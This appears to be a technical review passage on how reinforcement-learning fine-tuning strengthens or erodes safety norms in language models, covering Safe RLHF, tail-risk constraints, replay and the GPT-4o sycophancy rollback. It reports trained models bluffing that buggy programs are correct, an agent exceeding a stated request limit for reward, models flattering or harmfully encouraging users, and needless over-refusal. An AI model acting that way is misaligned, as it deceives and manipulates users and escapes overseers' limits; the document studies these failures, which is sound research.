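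A pass rate of 98% can therefore occur whether or not the safety limit is affecting training. If the limit is 2% violations, the safety term may be opposing helpfulness at every step, whereas with a 5% limit the same policy would have a price of zero. Developers can tell whether the limit is having an effect by logging the price, or by lifting the limit briefly to see whether violations increase.

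A safety limit allows any violation rate up to that limit. If a policy breaks a rule 0.1% of the time and the limit is 1%, the adjustable penalty for violations falls to zero, and training for helpfulness can increase violations tenfold before the penalty rises again.

In Safe RLHF, the response can be slower still, because Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the price:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average C − limit)

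The price never reaches zero, but it changes more slowly as it gets smaller. Suppose α is 0.04, their later setting, and average cost stays 2 points below the limit for 1,000 updates. A price of 1 falls to about 0.012. If average cost then rises to 2 points above the limit, the price needs roughly another 1,000 updates to return to 1. The standard rule would raise the price from zero to 1 in 13 updates.

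### An unsafe start and a safer one

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model. Crowdworkers judged its responses harmful on 53.08% of the test prompts. After three rounds of collecting preferences and retraining all the models, the figure had fallen to 2.45%. The model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses in human judges' comparisons, also rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

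They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the adjustable weight.

The model soon responded safely to most of the original safety prompts, so from the second round the researchers attacked it by hand and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. They also tightened the limit from 0 to −3. Both changes probably helped keep the price from falling. By the third round, according to the researchers, the model was already safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness.

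The method did badly on models that were safer to begin with. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline on two such models. On HarmBench, the rate of harmful answers rose from 7.5% to 41.3% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and from 13.8% to 32.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A slack limit could produce this result, since the price would fall and training would favor helpfulness. But the Qwen model's score on MATH also fell, from 74.8% to 44.6%, so the training may simply have damaged the model. Knowing the price during training would help separate these explanations.

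### Stopping the oscillation

In the ten-round example, the model averages about 2 harmful responses per 100 over a full cycle, as intended. But a developer who stopped after round 5 would release a model that gave no harmful responses, and one who stopped after round 9 would release a model that gave twice as many as the limit allows.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple game to explain the problem. Two players adjust their numbers simultaneously, and each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly each player's number affects the other's. With ασ = 0.1, each full turn around the solution is about 37% wider than the last. Averaging over all the steps gives the solution, but developers deploy the model from the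 last step.

They fix this by predicting the next policy and price, and using those predictions in the actual updates. The price can then start rising before harm crosses the limit. They prove that the final policy converges to the best one if training can adjust the probability of each response directly. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets close to the best one.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable price with a fixed penalty that applies only while average cost exceeds the limit. A satisfied limit then has no effect on training, but the full penalty returns as soon as the policy crosses it. The penalty has to be large enough, which in the example means above 1.

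*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used in training to respect the safety limits, because guarantees about the final policy don't cover the earlier ones. The requirement includes the slightly altered copies that the method runs to collect feedback. The paper proves that its algorithm meets this requirement with high probability, which matters most when people or real tools are exposed to the model during training.

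GRPO adds a further complication, because its normalization can change the price. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when the trainer adds reward and cost before normalizing, the price that actually applies is

λ × (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the total)

If only the cost varies within a group, this equals 1, however small λ is, just as a fixed weight cancels.

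The researchers tested this on an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. When they normalized reward and cost separately, the prices worked as intended and violations rose towards the limit. When they added reward and cost before normalizing, violations stayed near zero even though the prices were small. The researchers prefer separate normalization because it follows the specification, but for a serious safety rule, a developer might prefer near-zero violations.

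In a driving simulator, each of three rules had a target of 99% compliance. With separate normalization, training raised the share of real test scenes without an at-fault collision only from 95.3% to 95.7%. The share in which the car stayed on the drivable area rose from 78.9% to 92.8%.

The researchers left traffic lights out of these limits because the model almost always obeyed them. In synthetic test scenes, traffic-light compliance was 98.1% before this training. It fell to around 97% in four runs with fixed weights on the other rules, but rose to 98.6% with limits on those rules and separate normalization. Including traffic lights in the reward as a veto was not enough to prevent a drop, as compliance in that run was 96.9%.

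### Grave harm under a low average

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits the average cost, which can be low even when a few responses are terrible. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of +5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies the limit of zero although the second response is unsafe. They trained a model that was already below the limit on average, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not make it any safer.

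Two hypothetical policies show how much the choice of measure matters. Every response from policy A has a cost of −5. Of 1,000 responses from policy B, 995 have a cost of −6 and five have a cost of +100.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −5 | −5.47 |
| Share of responses above zero | 0% | 0.5% |
| Average cost, counting negative costs as zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% | −5 | +47 |

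Policy B looks safer when judged by average cost. It would also pass a 1% limit on the violation rate, because the rate gives the same weight to a catastrophic response as to a mildly rude one.

RePO, a method from Peng and colleagues, counts negative costs as zero, so very safe responses can't make up for unsafe ones. It trains on helpfulness alone when a response is safe and adds a penalty when it isn't. The penalty's weight can only rise, up to a cap, so a long run of safe responses doesn't weaken it. On Alpaca-7B, 96.1% of RePO's responses met the cost limit of zero, compared with 90.6% for Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF model's average cost was −12.5, far below the limit, even though more than 9% of its responses exceeded it.

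If a penalty never falls, a cost model that wrongly scores a few safe responses above zero will keep raising the penalty until it reaches the cap, no matter how safe the policy is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also argues that enforcing a limit on every response makes training brittle, because the worst response then determines the objective.

A less extreme option is to control the tail of the distribution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions. The *value at risk* at level α is the reward that separates the worst fraction α of responses from the rest, and the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average reward within that fraction. For harm scores, the worst responses are those with the highest scores, as in the table's last row.

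*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of a trained policy's costs with that of a reference policy. It lines up both sets of costs from lowest to highest and requires the trained policy's weighted improvement over the reference to reach a set amount. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a form of CVaR. The formula leaves out any part of the range where the trained policy is worse than the reference, so with equal weights, a policy can meet the requirement by improving on harmless responses while its highest costs get worse. The guarantee of lower risk holds only if the trained policy is no worse than the reference anywhere in the range.

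They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and judged safety with the cost model used in training. The CVaR version gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for the version with equal weights. Its cost distribution had a better tail than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was slightly worse and its responses were less helpful. On HarmBench, an independent judge found its response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds.

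Tail measures also need examples from the tail. If a policy does something catastrophic once in 10,000 responses, 95% of batches of 512 contain no such response. The worst 1% of such a batch is about five responses, which may all be harmless, in which case training acts on small differences between their scores. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-reward responses more often, so that rare failures produce more updates.

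### Protecting ability instead

Niu and colleagues reverse the roles, so that the model learns safety and the constraint protects its general ability. Their method, NSPO, restricts how the weights can change. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, and the columns of K are the inputs it receives when the model processes ordinary text. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK

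and the layer's output on that text stays the same. Such changes lie in the *null space* of K. Niu and colleagues built K from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code. Before each update, they removed the part of the safety gradient that would noticeably change the layer's response to those inputs.

They also dropped the KL penalty. In their ablation, GRPO without the penalty made the model safe but reduced its general ability, while adding the penalty preserved more ability but made the model less safe. NSPO reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 13.8% to 0.5% and left its MATH score almost unchanged, at 75.1%.

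A later test reproduced only half of this result. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) applied NSPO to four models and measured harmful answers across seven benchmarks. All four models kept their general ability, but the average rate of harmful answers improved only on Qwen3-4B, from 2.87% to 1.18%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 4.59% to 4.68%, and the two Llama models didn't improve either. The models started from lower rates in this test, so they had less room to improve. Preserved ability alone doesn't show that the method works, because a projection that blocks most of the safety update would also preserve ability.

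The same projection could in principle protect a saturated safety norm while a model learns maths. Developers would build K from harmful requests that the model already refuses, and the layers' outputs on those requests would stay nearly fixed even without a signal from any safety reward. The protection would extend only to requests that resemble those used to build K.

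## Training that never mentions safety

Safety rewards and adjustable limits both need a judge that scores responses for harm, and many training runs have none. For example, a developer takes a model that already refuses harmful requests, trains it on maths or code, and rewards only correct answers. The reward then doesn't depend directly on whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests.

Training can still change how well the model follows the norm, in two ways. In *forgetting*, updates for the new task disturb the model's behaviour on prompts outside the training data. In *active erosion*, responses that break the norm earn more task reward than responses that keep it, so training makes violations more likely. Mixing in a few examples from earlier training may be enough to prevent forgetting, but active erosion continues as long as violations earn more reward.

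### How a task reward moves a norm

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derived a formula for how far a task reward shifts a norm that it leaves out. They use the same solution for training with a KL penalty of strength β as *Chasing the Tail*, with weights w(y) = e^(g(y)/β) set by the task reward g(y):

π*(y) = π₀(y) × w(y) / E₀[w]

Here π₀ is the starting model and E₀ is an average over its responses. Let s(y) be 1 if the response keeps the norm and 0 if it breaks it. The compliance rate is E₀[s] before training and E₀[s·w] / E₀[w] afterwards, so

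change in compliance = (E₀[s·w] − E₀[s] × E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov₀(s, w) / E₀[w]

The covariance is positive if compliant responses earn more task reward on average than violations, negative if they earn less, and zero if they earn the same. Cho and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the algebra gives an equality.

For example, suppose the starting model breaks a rule in 1% of its responses to a prompt, those violations always succeed at the task, and 1/β is 3. A success then has a weight of e³, or about 20.1, and a failure has a weight of 1. If compliant responses succeed half the time, their average weight is about 10.5, and the new violation rate is

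0.01 × 20.1 / (0.01 × 20.1 + 0.99 × 10.5) ≈ 1.9%

If compliant responses succeed only 5% of the time, their average weight is about 1.95 and violations rise to 9.4%. The table adds some other cases, and the last column gives the result as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero:

| Violations succeed | Compliant responses succeed | Violations after training, 1/β = 3 | With almost no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
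| 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 5% | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 16.9% | 100% |
| 0% | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The last column is closer to common practice. Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for their largest. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) uses no penalty. With almost no penalty, the final violation rate is the share of violations among the starting model's successful responses.

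For pass-or-fail rewards, the formula also implies that the violation rate on any one prompt can't exceed its starting value divided by the starting success rate. If the model initially solves the task half the time, violations can at most double. The risk is greatest on hard tasks, where a violation may be one of the few responses that succeed.

### Harm rates after training on maths and code

If compliance and task success are independent, the covariance is zero and the norm does not change. Cho and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for maths and code, and they tested it on Qwen2.5 models. They compared six models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting points, using five sets of harmful prompts and a classifier that marked each answer as harmful or not. On average, the harm rate fell by 3.2 percentage points, whereas it rose by 24.75 points for two models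 trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning examples.

The averages conceal a difference between starting models. The table gives the harm rates on BeaverTails, the largest collection, and the change over all five collections with every prompt counted equally:

| Starting model | Training | BeaverTails before | BeaverTails after | Change over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B | RL on maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 points |
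| Math-7B | RL on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 |
| 7B | RL on maths | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 |
| 7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| 7B-Instruct | RL on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 |
| 32B-Instruct | RL on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 |
| 32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | +15.2 |
| 32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | +34.3 |

The average harm rate fell only because of the two runs that started from Math-7B, a specialised maths model that already answered most harmful requests harmfully, so those runs are weak evidence about whether training preserves a safety norm. In the other four runs, the harm rate rose by an average of 2.4 points. The 32-billion-parameter model was the safest at the start, and its harm rate on BeaverTails rose by more than half, from 0.099 to 0.157. With 1,000 prompts, that increase is too large to be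 sampling error in the test, although it comes from a single training run.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more reliable. Starting from the same 32B model, reinforcement learning on maths raised the overall harm rate by 4 points, while the two supervised datasets raised it by 15 and 34. Reinforcement learning still weakened the norm, but much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for when independence fails. The change in compliance can't exceed √χ², where χ² measures how far training moves the model's probabilities. Suppose the starting model succeeds half the time and β is tiny. Training then doubles the probability of every successful response and removes the rest, so χ² = 0.5 × 2² − 1 = 1, and the bound is 1. A compliance rate can't change by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Even if the starting model succeeded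 99% of the time, the bound would allow violations to rise by 10 percentage points. The bound is this loose because it doesn't depend on how rare violations were before training.

More basically, the formula doesn't account for how training on one prompt affects responses to others. The harmful prompts in these tests weren't in the training data, and training gave no reward for answering them, so the ideal solution leaves the model's behaviour on them unchanged. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for a maths problem can also change whether the model refuses a harmful request.

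### Why training on a model's own responses forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this kind of side effect in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, with dozens of settings for each. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and the model's scores on older benchmarks barely moved as it learned the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar performance on the new task but lost much more of its old abilities.

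They attribute this to reinforcement learning being *on-policy*, meaning that it trains on responses the current model wrote. Each update shifts probability among responses the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text from elsewhere, which may be very unlike anything it would write. They prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards and under some simplifying conditions, policy gradient training ends at the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

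They also found that this divergence, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, where the best measure of how far the weights had moved explained 58%. For language models, the divergence explained 71%. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close to the starting model.

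But a policy can stay close to the starting model and still break the rule. The closest policy that always succeeds is the starting model restricted to its successful responses, shown in the last column of the table of examples. When compliant responses succeed 5% of the time, that policy breaks the rule 16.8% of the time and has a divergence of 2.82 from the starting model. A policy that always succeeds and never breaks the rule has a divergence of 3.01, so the preference for the nearest solution favours the policy that breaks the rule. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't test refusal or harmful behaviour.

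*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) included two safety datasets in its tests for forgetting. On Countdown, a number puzzle, supervised fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points with no average loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when the researchers trained Llama models to follow instructions. Supervised training on the model's own correct responses also caused little forgetting, provided the researchers sampled new responses at the start of each pass through the data. These results average safety with maths and general knowledge, so they could hide a small rise in safety violations.

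The two teams disagree about the cause. Chen and colleagues credit on-policy data and report that the link between divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) supports the emphasis on divergence with a proof about self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes when given extra context. The training text is on-policy, but the model drifts further than necessary to reach the same success rate, because the target for each word isn't the closest one.

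### When violations pay

Staying close offers little protection if the responses that earn the highest reward are violations. Shen (2026) built such tasks for a 4-billion-parameter agent in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. In one, the agent completes computing jobs with its own resources and a limited number of requests to an outside service. Its instructions state the limit, but nothing enforces it, and extra requests let the agent finish more work. The agent can always meet the basic goal within the limit, but it must exceed the limit to earn the highest reward.

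Shen trained one agent on the task reward alone and another with a penalty of 1 for any violation during the task:

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Gains reward that no compliant attempt could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when the limit is raised | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

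A developer who looked only at the work would see clear progress from task training. The agent also kept most of its gain in ability under the penalty, doing more work than before when it had permission to use more requests. The penalty has to exceed the difference between the best reward the agent can get by violating and the best it can get by complying. Otherwise, violating still earns at least as much reward.

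The agent already broke the limit in 27.1% of attempts before training, so violations were far from rare. But Shen also examined nine cases in which the starting model committed no violations in 36 attempts, and violations appeared after training. A true rate of up to about 8% could still produce 36 clean attempts, so training may have amplified existing violations that were too rare to show up.

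Mixing in tasks that don't reward violations only slowed the rise in rewarded violations. After the same amount of training, their rate reached 18.8% when a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations and 81.3% when all did. With further training, the rate for the one-quarter mixture reached 97.9%.

Violations can come to dominate even when a compliant response can earn the highest reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) considers a model that must judge whether a program is correct. Calling it correct earns a fixed reward b, because that verdict isn't checked. Calling it buggy earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, the honest answer therefore earns r with probability p, the chance that the model finds such an input, while calling the program correct always earns b.

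In a group that contains both kinds of answer, the honest ones earn more on average if

p × r / b > 1

If r is 1.2 times b and the model finds a working input 75% of the time, the ratio is 0.9 and training favours the bluff. The best possible response is still honest, since r is larger than b, but to reach it, training has to make successful honest answers more common before bluffs replace the honest attempts.

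This matters for the covariance formula because the worked example assumes that training can pick out the compliant responses that succeed. If the model can learn only whether to comply, and chance decides the rest, the weight of compliance depends on its average reward. Violations then rise to 4.3% instead of 1.9% in the example with 50% success, and to 100% instead of 2% with almost no penalty. Cho and colleagues' version allows for this because it gives each pattern of reasoning a fixed success rate.

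Bottman and Oblomkov separated the two possibilities with a control they call a lottery. It rewarded honest answers at random, at the starting model's success rate, so the model couldn't raise its reward by finding better evidence. Most of these experiments used a logic task with the same structure as the program task. In nine matched pairs of runs with a ratio below 1, all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. With the real checker, five runs ended at least 60% honest, two collapsed and two ended in between. In four runs at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%. It then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model's evidence improved, which a calculation from the starting model alone would not have predicted.

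Honesty is the nearly saturated norm with the clearest results. The model in those four runs was 99% honest before training and at most 3% honest after training at a ratio of 0.80. The collapsed models could still internally distinguish true cases from false ones. A simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before training ranked true cases above false ones at least 92% of the time when applied to the collapsed models.

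Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for honesty and cutting it once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, this kept honesty at 67% or more with a ratio where the untrained model's honesty fell to 4–15%.

### Spillover from harmless prompts

Training can also teach a habit that is right on the training prompts and wrong elsewhere. On correct programs, for example, "correct" is the right verdict. Every update that makes the model say so more often can also make it say so about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov add this effect to their condition for honesty to rise:

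p × r / b > 1 + κ

They weight p towards problems on which the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ is the push from the other prompts, multiplied by how strongly an update on those prompts affects the verdict on buggy ones. They estimated this strength by comparing gradient directions. In the logic task, the strength was close to 1, so an update on one kind of problem moved the verdict on the other kind almost as much as on its own.

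In one run, a 3-billion-parameter coding model recognised 26% of buggy programs after ten steps of training on both buggy and correct programs, compared with 92% when trained on buggy programs alone. But the model trained only on buggy programs soon called every program buggy. The spillover from correct programs usually fades as the model settles on the right verdict for them and their groups stop producing a training signal.

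Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found a similar effect in models that learn to use a search engine. They trained four Qwen and Llama models on ordinary factual questions, rewarding correct answers and proper format. A query that closely repeats the question usually works well for finding the answer. Before this training, the models tended to turn a harmful request into a harmless query, such as one about the legal consequences.

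In ordinary use, the trained models' refusal scores on harmful requests stayed within one point of the original models'. But when Yang and colleagues prompted a search before the model could refuse, the safety of the trained models' queries was up to 68.6% lower than the original models' for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama. They ran each of the 16 training setups only once, but the decline appeared in both model families, at all four sizes and with both PPO and GRPO.

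Training changed how the model writes queries, which the model practised at every step. Training left the refusal norm intact, so a standard refusal benchmark would have shown no change.

The remedy didn't need harmful prompts either. Before training, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful queries from harmless ones. During training on ordinary questions, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a query's activations pointed in the harmful direction. This happened for about 10% of the Qwen model's ordinary queries, so responses that any safety judge would pass still received different rewards. Within 200 steps, the penalty restored query safety to its original level with little loss of accuracy. The researchers tested the repaired models only with the same probe they had used to find the problem.

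### Earlier safety training as a buffer

On-policy training can reinforce a violation only after the model produces one. Safety training that makes violations rare may therefore keep them rare during later training, even if the new reward favours them. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested this on 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward was a simulated user's satisfaction, which can also conflict with safety in deployed products. Half of the users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as returning to drinking, and the rest were open to caution. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated the users who wanted encouragement than the others.

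When playing a therapist, larger models learned less harmful behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Safety training seems to explain this better than size. Two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no chat or safety training, became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no harmful exploitation. The comparison can't fully isolate safety training, because chat models differ from base models in other ways.

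In two other settings, the relationship reversed. Larger models became more harmful when a general chatbot gave advice about risky plans (+0.81) and when it discussed politics (+0.72). To find out why, the researchers altered the advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. Larger models were again less harmful only when the researchers also removed style differences that revealed which users wanted approval. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle cues.

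The strength of the buffer was hard to predict before training. Three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters started with no measurable difference in how they treated the two kinds of user. The 4-billion-parameter model still showed no difference through the first half of training, then became more harmful than the two smallest models in its family. Most standard safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would change. Scores for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, were a strong predictor only in the advice setting.

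Any protection that comes from harmful responses being rare should also weaken in longer runs. Each of these runs sampled 3,000 responses, about half of them to users who wanted harmful encouragement. If a model gave those users such encouragement once in 10,000 responses, a run would have a 14% chance of containing even one case. A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's could contain hundreds, and training would reinforce each one that received a higher reward than the safe responses in its group.

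Eshuijs and colleagues also conclude that off-policy training bypasses the buffer, because the harmful responses don't have to come from the model's current behaviour. Earlier work with the same kind of users selected the highest- and lowest-scoring of 160 responses, which lets a rare harmful strategy into the training data much sooner.

### Held, eroded or reinforced

On prompts in the training data, whether training weakens or strengthens a norm depends mainly on which responses get more reward. The norm holds if responses that violate it do as well at the task as responses that comply. It erodes if violations do better, and erodes faster if successful compliant responses are rare or hard to learn. It grows stronger if violations do worse, even though the reward doesn't include it.

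A developer can check this before training by sampling responses and comparing the violation rate among the successful ones with the overall rate. If rewards are graded, the developer should also check the highest-scoring responses separately. The developer needs to repeat the comparison during training because success rates change, and needs many samples if violations are rare.

Reinforcement can go too far. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the ratio to 3, two coding models caught more bugs, but the share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one and from 74% to 52% for the other. If a safety norm grew stronger in this way, the model would probably refuse more requests needlessly.

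The norm holds on prompts outside the training data if updates for the new task have little effect on the relevant behaviour. This is more likely when training is on-policy and the model diverges little from its starting point. The search experiments show why tests have to cover actions as well as refusals. None of these studies measured a norm that the starting model broke only once in 10,000 responses, so it is still unknown whether such norms survive long training on other tasks.

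### Replaying old examples

The most direct protection against forgetting is to put some of the old prompts back into training. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several methods from *continual learning*, the study of how to learn new tasks without losing old ones. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama model safety training and then fine-tuned it on grade-school maths:

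| Method | What it does | Harmful requests that succeed | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| DER | Replays safety prompts and matches the safe model's stored outputs | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| LwF | Keeps internal activations on the maths data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4% |
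| MagMax | Combines the weights from both stages afterwards | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |

Restricting weight changes worked worst, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the distance the weights move predicts forgetting poorly. DER used only 250 safety examples. In a harder test, 10% of the fine-tuning data trained the model to answer harmful requests. With DER, harmful requests then succeeded 2.3% of the time with 250 safety examples and 3.5% with 50. When the harmful share rose to 30%, the rate was only 4.8%.

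In the test with 10% harmful data, the DER model over-refused, rejecting 14.4% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. LwF, which stores no safety examples, refused only 3.0%. But LwF no longer protected the model when harmful examples made up 20% of the data, and 55.6% of harmful requests succeeded.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which causes much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. If the model nearly always refuses, adding harmful prompts with a safety reward to a GRPO run would mostly produce groups with identical rewards, which provide no training signal. DER's loss avoids this problem because it compares the model's output probabilities with stored ones, so it can correct drift before any response fails. A KL anchor on stored safety prompts would work in much the same way.

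How well replay works also depends on what the stored examples cover. A collection of refused requests might preserve refusals throughout a long training run on maths, but it would probably have done little to stop Shen's agent from breaking its instructions by making too many requests to a service it had permission to use.

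## Two incidents in production training

Researchers designed the experiments described so far to isolate a single cause. Companies that train commercial models change many things at once and rarely publish what went wrong. OpenAI and Google have each described a case in which a change to the rewards had an unwanted effect. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company withdrew it within days. In October 2026, Google described a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts taught a model to mention them less. The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google used it to explain how it trains its Gemini models.

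### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains these models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

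OpenAI released the combined update on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

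OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account adds that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't say what that signal measured.

### A restraint that looks idle

If OpenAI is right, the primary signal was still doing something important while the model already behaved acceptably. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can reply candidly or flatter the user. The starting model does each half the time. The candid reply scores higher by d, and a KL penalty of strength β keeps the policy near the starting model. The solution used earlier for task rewards then gives

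share of flattering replies = 1 / (1 + e^(d/β))

With d = 0.3 and β = 0.05, the model flatters the user 0.25% of the time. About 98% of groups of eight contain no flattering reply, so the preference for candour almost never produces a training signal. If a developer removed the preference because the model no longer seemed to need it, the KL penalty would gradually pull the model back to flattering the user half the time.

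Now suppose an update contains three changes, each of which reduces the candid reply's lead by 0.1:

| Changes included | Lead of the candid reply | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.25% |
| One | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| Two | 0.1 | 11.9% |
| Three | 0 | 50% |

Testing each change separately can miss a large combined effect. Each change alone raises the rate of flattery by only about 1.6 percentage points. Adding three such increases predicts a rate of about 5%, but the combined update produces a rate of 50%, because each change multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4.

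A new reward can weaken the restraint on flattery even if it gives both replies the same score. If it takes 40% of the total weight, the candid reply's lead falls from 0.3 to 0.18, and flattery rises from 0.25% to 2.7%. Diluting the original reward this way can't push flattery above the starting model's 50%, but a new reward that favours flattery can. OpenAI suspects both effects, saying that the primary signal lost influence and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

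### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but sycophancy also affects people who ask for ordinary advice. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called that decision wrong.

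Another weakness of the A/B tests was that they relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in these tests. If people tend to approve of flattery, a reward based on their approval will encourage it, and the more flattering model will then score higher on tests that also measure approval.

Answers became more balanced after the rollback, which is good evidence that the update caused the problem but doesn't show which part was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report a comparison run without the new signal. It says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The fresher data could also have contributed.

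Alternatively, the primary signal may never have restrained sycophancy much. If agreeable answers earned more thumbs-up ratings, the covariance formula predicts that the new signal would have made them more common even if the primary signal had been neutral. The policy may also have exploited errors in the new signal, as can happen with learned reward models. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have had to train versions with and without each signal and compare how sycophantic they were.

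Most of the changes OpenAI announced afterwards concern testing and release. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try models early. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy. An explicit criterion against sycophancy would at least make a decline easier to notice than a general reward that discourages it only implicitly.

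### Google's penalty for shortcuts

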